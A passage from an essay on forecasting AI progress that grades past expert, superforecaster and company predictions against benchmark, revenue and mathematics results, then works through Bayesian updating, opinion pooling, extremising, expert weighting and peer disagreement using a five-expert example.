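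One of those longer-term differences was over how long AI would take to far exceed people in every relevant field. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for the others. The groups disagreed less about what AI might eventually do than about how soon. Their forecasts of AI doing severe harm of some kind were much closer over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

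The disagreement about a jump is easier to resolve now than it was for the participants in 2023, because some of the predictions concern the next year or two. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027, whereas most of the LEAP panel expected AGI to be decades away. These are different events, and a sceptic who thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate could accept the first prediction without expecting AGI much sooner. But if 2028 begins with no such researcher and no sign of one, that will be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's model of progress.

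## What the record of past forecasts shows

People have been making testable predictions about AI for at least a decade, and the dates for many of them have passed. Panels of experts, superforecasters and members of the public mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders and other prominent enthusiasts often expected too much too soon. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to change the economy little so far.

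### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

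| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The specialists expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The specialists expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

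Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, the result suggests that expertise improves short-term forecasts less than one might hope. Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

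### Benchmarks, task length and revenue since 2025

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
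|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, 2025: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | LEAP experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
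| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd forecast a higher FrontierMath score than most of the panel did, yet AI reached roughly the score he expected for 2030 more than three years early.

The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* is less impressive than it looks. A reader commented below the article that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), but earlier models had already solved three between them. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, perhaps on a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change. By either score, AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

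The time-horizon forecast shows most clearly what went wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, which would require the horizon to double about every seven months, METR's original estimate. METR's January 2026 estimate of a doubling every 131 days was already public and would have given about 5.8 hours. The median expert was in effect predicting a return to the old rate, and Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey had closed. Todd, who predicted six hours, says he made a milder version of this mistake in earlier forecasts, often choosing a figure halfway between the slow trend and the fast one.

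People who followed AI closely could forecast benchmarks quite well a year ahead. Epoch AI scored forecasts from 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on Cybench, a computer security test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion annualised when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

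Revenue figures also depend on accounting. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. If Anthropic's $65 billion were reduced by the same proportion, it would be about $46 billion, still more than *AI 2027* predicted.

That scenario, published in April 2025, was one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time, and it has held up better than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. Some parts of the forecast did much worse. For example, they had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only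 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and some of their results depend on choices they made afterwards. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of their original model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by their published curve, which contained an error. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the 80% time horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* has a good record on benchmarks and revenue but, if Naam's figures are right, a poor one on what AI can reliably do on the job.

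### The mathematics forecasts

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were further off than any of these. In December 2024, their median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

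The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November, when Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The forecast was off by 28 years. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so arguably the AI didn't do it alone, but that hardly makes the forecast more accurate.

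LEAP's question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the experts' upper and lower quartiles for 2040 as 81% and 30%. If the chance is the same every year, these imply only about 13% and 3% by November 2026. Even the optimists on the panel were probably surprised by how soon it happened.

Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the speed of progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

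The researchers' earlier forecasts had looked much better. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares their 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about the same 32 milestones. By his count, the 2016 respondents had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did far worse. AI had reached nine milestones by the time he wrote, all earlier than they had predicted and some even before the survey. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

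Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. He also mentions Platt's law, an old observation that people always predict transformative AI in about 30 years. The 2054 forecast was exactly 30 years away when the researchers made it. That may be a coincidence, but people would also give such an answer if they meant "hard but not impossible" and had no detailed view of the date.

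### Predictions that came too early

Other well-known forecasts predicted progress too early. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, lists several. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marks this false in the relevant sense, though readers disagreed about whether Amodei meant lines of code or useful work. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. AI proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than eleven months after that deadline, so the forecast was much closer than the researchers' estimate of 2054.

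Delays of about that length are common. One prediction was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, by the end of 2025, but the best score then was 37.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months happens in six to 18 months.

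jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it. They were looking at different people. Someone who volunteers a striking prediction about next year usually expects something dramatic, whereas a panel's members all answer the same questions, including those who expect little. The same selection affects the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website on which only one of five settled predictions came true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% is not a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy.

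The deadline for Anthropic's boldest prediction has not quite passed. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but it still falls short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

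Sceptics also made some correct forecasts. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The lack of large economic effects is a success for forecasters who expected capable AI to spread slowly. Those who expected it because they thought AI would barely improve were right for the wrong reason.

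### How far accuracy carries over

These results contain fewer independent tests than they seem to. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes shared one main cause, the faster-than-expected improvement of language models, so together they favor the specialists' forecasts by little more than a single ratio of two to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and the results would favor the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65. The results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon overlap in a similar way.

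Most of the questions were also about test scores a year or two ahead. Experts who missed those scores often did so because they expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. Their errors are a good reason to take the recent, faster trend seriously, but they are much weaker evidence for a further jump, because a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have done well without predicting one.

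Short-term accuracy also doesn't show who is right about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views of the risks by 2100. A more useful test will be the tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%.

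A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then develop into agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture; for example, he expected a large surge in AI propaganda. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly shape what happens to AI. If so, a ten-year forecast of capability depends partly on events such as a pause in development, which benchmark trends cannot predict.

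AI forecasters raise the same problem. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on the test by July. Good Judgment had warned in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the test uses human results from 2024 and includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI can easily get data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn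 how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question.

### Changing a forecast after a surprise

How much a surprise should change a forecast depends on what the rival views predicted and on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a slow model of AI progress and 30% to a fast one. The slow model gave an acceleration this year a 4% chance, and the fast model gave it 40%. If the acceleration certainly happened, the slow model's probability becomes

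(0.70 × 0.04) / (0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 19%

If the measurement always detects a real acceleration but also gives a false alarm in 20% of cases without one, the probability of a reported acceleration is 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96, or 23.2%, under the slow model. Under the fast model it is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 52%. A report of acceleration would then lower the probability of the slow model only from 70% to 51%. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, it would fall to 32%, compared with 19% if there were no false alarms.

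The AI Futures model was in a similar position to the slow model when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up to which even their most aggressive forecast had given less than 4%. This is a serious miss, but judging how much less to trust the model requires a rival that gave the result a higher chance. If every model had given it 4%, the result would be no reason to prefer one over another, though it might be a reason to doubt them all or the measurement.

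This could easily be a false alarm. METR allowed for an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, and its figure of 80% for AI's share was a guess. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast but AI accounts for only half of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.45, which would be less surprising under the model. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute gives some reason to think AI's contribution is smaller.

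The miss does bear on one assumption, which is how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it expected less of this speedup. If METR is right, that change made the model worse.

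### Whether people change their minds in one direction only

Tadepalli also objects that people's updates on METR's report were "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that evidence of fast progress moves people much more than evidence of slow progress does. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Dwarkesh Patel, who had been sceptical of a jump within five years, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Many sceptics remain. Several people changing their minds after reading the same report is also much weaker evidence than several separate findings.

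Probability theory gives a test of the charge. The forecaster in the example should expect a report of acceleration with a probability of about 32%. The slow model's probability should fall to 51% if the report comes and rise to 79% if it doesn't. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 70%. Anyone who would lower the probability after a report of acceleration but leave it at 70% after an uneventful year is updating in one direction only. This mistake is easy to make because a dramatic report attracts more attention than an uneventful year.

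The AI Futures Project can partly defend itself, since its December 2025 model moved its forecast later. A forecaster who starts out too pessimistic about AI's abilities should keep revising upwards until the forecast is about right, so a run of changes in the same direction doesn't prove bias. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a case where Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 exceeded its author's expectations. That could have been ordinary variation, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. However, a forecaster who can already tell that the next surprise will probably be in the same direction should revise the forecast now.

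Tadepalli's charge is therefore hard to settle from the direction of the changes alone. It would be easier to judge if forecasters said in advance how much they would change their forecasts after a disappointing result. Google's recovery and the modest speed-up implied by OpenAI's staff survey both count somewhat against a runaway feedback loop. Someone who brought their forecast forward by two years because of METR's report should probably move it back at least a little because of this evidence.

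## Combining conflicting probabilities into one forecast

Someone who has to plan for a qualitative jump may need a single probability even though the experts disagree. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, and the result can vary greatly with the method. Suppose five experts put the probability of a jump by 2036 at 2%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 60%. The median is 5%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 12%, and the arithmetic mean is about 26%.

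By 1986, statisticians had proposed enough ways to combine conflicting probabilities for Genest and Zidek to sort them into a taxonomy in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no one method suits every occasion. A forecaster therefore has to ask which method's assumptions fit the particular disagreement.

### Three answers from the same five experts

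The median of the five answers is 5%, the middle value when they are in order. Their arithmetic mean is 129/5 = 25.8%.

The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, p/(1 − p). Averaging the logarithms of the odds and exponentiating gives the same result.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.0204 | −3.89 |
| B | 2% | 0.0204 | −3.89 |
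| C | 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
| D | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| E | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The logarithms average −1.98. This converts to odds of e^(−1.98) = 0.138 and a probability of 0.138/1.138, or about 12%. *Aggregating forecasts* points out that one can also take the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, provided one then rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. Without rescaling, the panel's forecast would be 9.4% for a jump and 68.1% for no jump, leaving 22.5% unaccounted for.

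Changes to individual answers affect the three methods very differently. The median would stay at 5% if D and E went from 60% to 99%, but it would rise to 60% if C alone went from 5% to 60%. If A said 0.01% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 12% to 4.5%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said. This sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a serious weakness here, because nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 1-in-10,000 chance of a jump by 2036 from a 1-in-50 chance.

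### When each method is right

The median suits a panel in which some experts may have answered in error, for example by misreading the question, because it gives an extreme answer no more influence than a moderate one. For this panel, however, it does not reflect that two of the five experts think a jump is more likely than not.

The arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of several rival models is true and nobody knows which. If each expert's model has a one-in-five chance of being the true one, the probability of a jump is

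(1/5 × 2%) + (1/5 × 2%) + (1/5 × 5%) + (1/5 × 60%) + (1/5 × 60%) = 25.8%

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after the experts update on evidence they all see. Suppose all five experts learn something that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds triple, so the 2% answers become 5.8%, the 5% becomes 13.6% and the 60% answers become 81.8%. The arithmetic mean of the new answers is 38%, but pooling first and then tripling the odds of the pooled 25.8% gives 51%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 29% in either order.

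Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem*, proved that under certain technical conditions, geometric pooling is the only method that has it. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without it, someone can influence the group's forecast by choosing whether to disclose evidence before or after the forecasts are pooled. They conclude that arithmetic averaging can be defended as a fair compromise between people but not as a good way of using their evidence.

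That conclusion holds if the experts' weights are fixed, but not if each weight is the probability that an expert's model is true. The new evidence was more likely under the optimists' models, so it should also raise those models' weights. Bayes' rule raises D and E's combined weight from 40% to 58%. The weighted mean of the updated answers is then 51%, the same as if the forecasts had been pooled first, rather than the 38% calculated without updating the weights.

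The argument from new evidence also assumes that the experts agree on what the evidence means. In Genest's theorem they share a likelihood, which here means they all accept the factor of three. Forecasters who read METR's assessment of Anthropic did not agree on any such factor, so the theorem is a weaker reason to prefer the geometric mean for AI forecasts than it first appears.

Geometric pooling can also give different answers depending on how the question is divided. Suppose the panel forecasts three outcomes: a jump by 2031, a jump between 2031 and 2036, and no jump by 2036. A, B and C split their probability of a jump equally between the two periods, while D and E put 50% on the earlier one and 10% on the later one. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives an 11.4% probability of a jump by 2036, compared with 12.1% when the question was yes or no. The arithmetic means for the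 two periods are 20.9% and 4.9%, which add to the original 25.8%.

For a jump by 2036, the arithmetic mean is usually the better starting point, because optimists and sceptics disagree largely about which model of progress is right. The geometric mean would be better if all five used roughly the same model and differed only through small errors of judgement. A forecaster who thinks both sources of disagreement are present could reasonably choose a figure between 12% and 26%.

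### Extremising

Averaging forecasts can give a probability that is too close to 50%. If several people each have different evidence pointing the same way, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the pooled forecast should be more confident than their individual forecasts. Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

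*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that the coin is two-headed are 2:1, a probability of 2/3. Suppose two forecasters have each seen one flip of this coin come up heads, so both report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so nobody can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 without knowing how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

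Satopää and colleagues turned this into a general model. On a scale similar to log odds, the typical factor by which one should stretch the average of N experts is

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

Here δ is the share of all relevant information that each expert holds, λ is the share of one expert's information that any other expert also holds, and δ′ is the share of all relevant information that the group holds together. For two experts who each hold 30% of the relevant information, the factor is 2.6 if none of their information overlaps, 1.5 if half does and 1.1 if nine-tenths does. If they hold the same information, the factor is 1, which means no extremising.

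Extremising has improved pooled forecasts of international events, where forecasters may follow different news and know different countries. People who forecast AI mostly study the same few sources, such as METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and the companies' own reports. If five experts read the same report and each conclude that a jump has an 80% chance, extremising by squaring the odds would raise the pooled forecast to 94% without any new evidence to support the increase.

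The overlap matters just as much when the panel is large. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the pooled result is very sensitive to how much the sources depend on one another. By a standard formula, n equally accurate experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are as informative as only about two. If experts share a bias or are overconfident, it may be right to move the pooled forecast towards 50%, a correction that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising.

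Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% also assumes that the experts would have started at 50% without their evidence, an assumption Satopää and colleagues made for simplicity. Raising the panel's pooled odds to the power 1.5 lowers its forecast from 12% to 5%. But if all five experts had started from a base rate of 5%, the pooled 12% would mean that their combined evidence favours a jump, and the same correction measured from 5% would raise the forecast to 18%. Base rates for AI vary so much with the choice of reference class that forecasters may disagree about whether to raise or lower the pooled forecast.

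### Weighting experts by their track record

Another way to improve on a simple average is to give better forecasters more weight. If D and E have the best records on AI benchmarks and get twice the weight of the others, the arithmetic mean rises from 26% to 36%. If A and B are superforecasters with excellent records on politics and economics, and get double weight instead, the mean falls to 19%. The result depends on which kind of record is used to set the weights, and the experts may disagree about that.

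Roger Cooke set out the best-known formal method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The analyst first asks every expert test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not, such as last year's value of some quantity in their field. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, meant to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true answer.

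If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 questions, on average one true value will fall below the expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with a pattern of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83, while one whose ranges were too narrow, with a pattern of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a large weight by making their ranges wide enough to include everything. Experts below a chosen calibration cutoff get no weight.

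If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the method would give one about 140 times the weight of the other based on only 20 questions. That can be sensible when the test questions closely resemble the real one, as they might for the failure rate of a type of valve. For a qualitative jump in AI capabilities, the available test questions are short-term, and results on them have so far provided little evidence about who is right in the long term.

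Rare events make forecasters even harder to compare because they supply so few results. If events have a 2% chance of happening, it typically takes about 250 resolved events for the evidence to favour a forecaster who says 2% over one who says 5% by 20 to 1. Telling 2% from 60% would take only about four, but there aren't four independent, comparable jumps to test forecasters on. The panel's question will be settled only once. If no jump comes by 2036, that will favour A over D by only 2.45 to 1. A jump would favour D over A by 30 to 1, but by then the forecast would no longer be needed.

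Equal weights are a reasonable default for long-range AI forecasts. *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of earlier research, concluded that pooling can substantially improve accuracy and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complex ones. But an equally weighted average still depends on who is on the panel. Three sceptics and two optimists will give a different answer from two sceptics and three optimists, and if the people who picked the panel happened to know more sceptics, the average will reflect that.

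### Pooling dates

Averaging dates can be more misleading than averaging probabilities. Suppose one camp of experts expects a jump around 2029 and an equally large camp expects it around 2060. The average is about 2045, a date both camps consider unlikely. The table instead shows the experts' pooled probabilities for each decade.

| Period | Early camp | Late camp | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
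| 2027–2036 | 94% | 4% | 49% |
| 2037–2046 | 4% | 11% | 7.5% |
| 2047–2056 | 1% | 22% | 11.5% |
| 2057–2066 | 1% | 36% | 18.5% |
| After 2066, or never | 0% | 27% | 13.5% |

The pooled forecast has one peak in 2027–2036 and another in 2057–2066. Of the four decades from 2027 to 2066, the one containing the average date is the least likely. A planner who prepared for a jump in 2045 would probably be either far too late or more than a decade too early.

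The median of the pooled forecast isn't a good summary either, because it is too sensitive to the weights. It falls in early 2038, but cutting the early camp's weight from 50% to 45% would move it to the end of 2043. The same cut would lower the probability of a jump by 2036 only from 49% to 44.5%, which reflects the small change in weights much better.

The two camps give different dates because they have different models. The jump comes early if AI research speeds itself up and late if it doesn't, and neither model makes 2045 likely. A single peak in the middle would be right if the camps were measuring the same thing with random error. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* describes how the US standards institute combines different laboratories' estimates of a physical constant, such as Planck's constant, into one recommended value. If two laboratories get slightly different results,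 the truth may well lie between them.

Geometric pooling works badly here. If the two camps' forecasts are bell curves of the same width, one centred on 2029 and the other on 2060, pooling them geometrically produces a single bell curve of that width centred between 2044 and 2045. The method favours dates that neither camp rules out, even if neither thinks them likely. To combine dates from rival models, a forecaster should take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year.

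### What to believe when an equal disagrees

Pooling formulas help an outsider combine the five answers, but each expert must also decide whether to change their own forecast after hearing the others. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone who has the same evidence and seems equally good at judging it.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out in their heads how much each diner owes at a restaurant. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. In the past they have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen argues that each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. A reason for trusting oneself over a peer has to be independent of the disputed calculation, so the friend who got $43 cannot conclude that the other made a mistake just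 because the other's answer was not $43.

Not every answer deserves equal respect, however. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, we could safely dismiss that answer. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently skipped that check.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal-weight view, on which one should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Suppose two equally good judges of horse races often disagree about which horse won a close finish, and one of them is 70% confident of being right each time. After 100 disagreements, that judge would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that they were the better judge, without having seen any official results. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that the only way to avoid it is to give both judges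 an equal chance of being right.

The equal-weight view doesn't specify which average to use. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes it to mean that people who give a claim probabilities of 50% and 10% should both move to 30%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds would give 25%. For experts A and D, who say 2% and 60%, the two methods give 31% and 15%. Elga says that the view does not in general require simple averaging. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, found that with Elga's version, as with the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether people learn of the disagreement before or after other evidence.

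In another of Christensen's cases, which is closer to a dispute about AI, two doctors study the same patient and the same research. The first gives a 65% chance to the simpler of two explanations, while the second gives 65% to the other, which fits the data slightly better. If the first doctor admits that the second's way of weighing simplicity against fit is just as reasonable, it is hard to justify insisting on a painful treatment that helps only if the simpler explanation is true. A superforecaster who relies on base rates and a modeller who relies on a detailed account of AI research are in much the same position.

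Kelly's main objection is that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of a jump, and two careless forecasters say 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 80%, and that forecast would then be reasonable, although neither had a good reason for it. Or suppose one forecaster correctly says 20% and a peer says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one of them judged the evidence well. Kelly (2010) instead proposes the total evidence view, on which a reasonable forecast depends on both the original evidence and what the disagreement reveals about possible mistakes.

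Kelly is right that agreement between two people can't turn a bad argument into a good one, but his view is hard to apply. A forecaster who has misjudged the evidence usually feels as sure as one who has judged it well, so both may decide they are entitled to keep their own forecast. The total evidence view better explains what makes a forecast reasonable, but equal weighting is safer for a forecaster who can't tell whether they have made a mistake.

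Kelly also questions whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If 70% and a slightly lower probability are both reasonable, two people who disagree by that much have no obvious reason to change their estimates. This is convincing for small differences, but 2% and 60% could be equally reasonable only if the evidence about AI supported an extremely wide range of probabilities.

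The most common complaint about the equal-weight view is that it would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that people on opposite sides of a deep dispute seldom count as peers in his sense. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so even before considering abortion she expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken. If the disagreement goes deep enough, Ann has no neutral way to judge how reliable Beth is, and the equal-weight view has no definite implication.

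Optimists and sceptics about AI are often in Ann and Beth's position. Someone who thinks benchmark trends carry over to real work will regard a person who denies it as a poor judge of feedback loops and timelines too. This may be one reason eight weeks of argument in the 2023 adversarial collaboration moved the two sides so little. But Elga's reply makes it easy for each camp to listen only to its own members, and he acknowledges that his view still requires far more deference than most people show. AI forecasters also have a more neutral way to judge each other than Ann and Beth do, because they can compare their records on settled questions. A sceptic who finds that an optimist has been equally accurate has an independent reason to move at least part of the way towards the optimist's forecast, even if a short-term record can't show that they are peers on questions about 2036.

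## How to report a forecast on which experts disagree

Suppose again that five experts put the probability of a qualitative jump by 2036 at 2%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 60%. An author could report these forecasts accurately in at least five ways that leave readers with very different impressions.

| Format | Example | What it reveals | What it hides | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number with a range | 26%, with answers from 2% to 60% | The overall odds, in a form planners can use | That no expert is anywhere near 26% | Calibration, but only over many forecasts |
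| Separate camps | Sceptics 3%, optimists 60% | The split | How much weight each camp deserves | Which camp gave the outcome a higher probability |
| Conditional forecasts | 47% if AI runs a research project alone by 2028, 12% if not | What the forecast depends on | How likely the condition is, unless the author adds it | Only the forecast whose condition comes true |
| Scenarios without probabilities | Progress may slow, continue or accelerate | How different the outcomes could be | Which outcome is likely | Whether events fit any of the scenarios |
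| Levels of confidence | A jump is unlikely (low confidence) | How good the evidence is | The split, and the exact odds | Very little, because "unlikely" covers so many probabilities |

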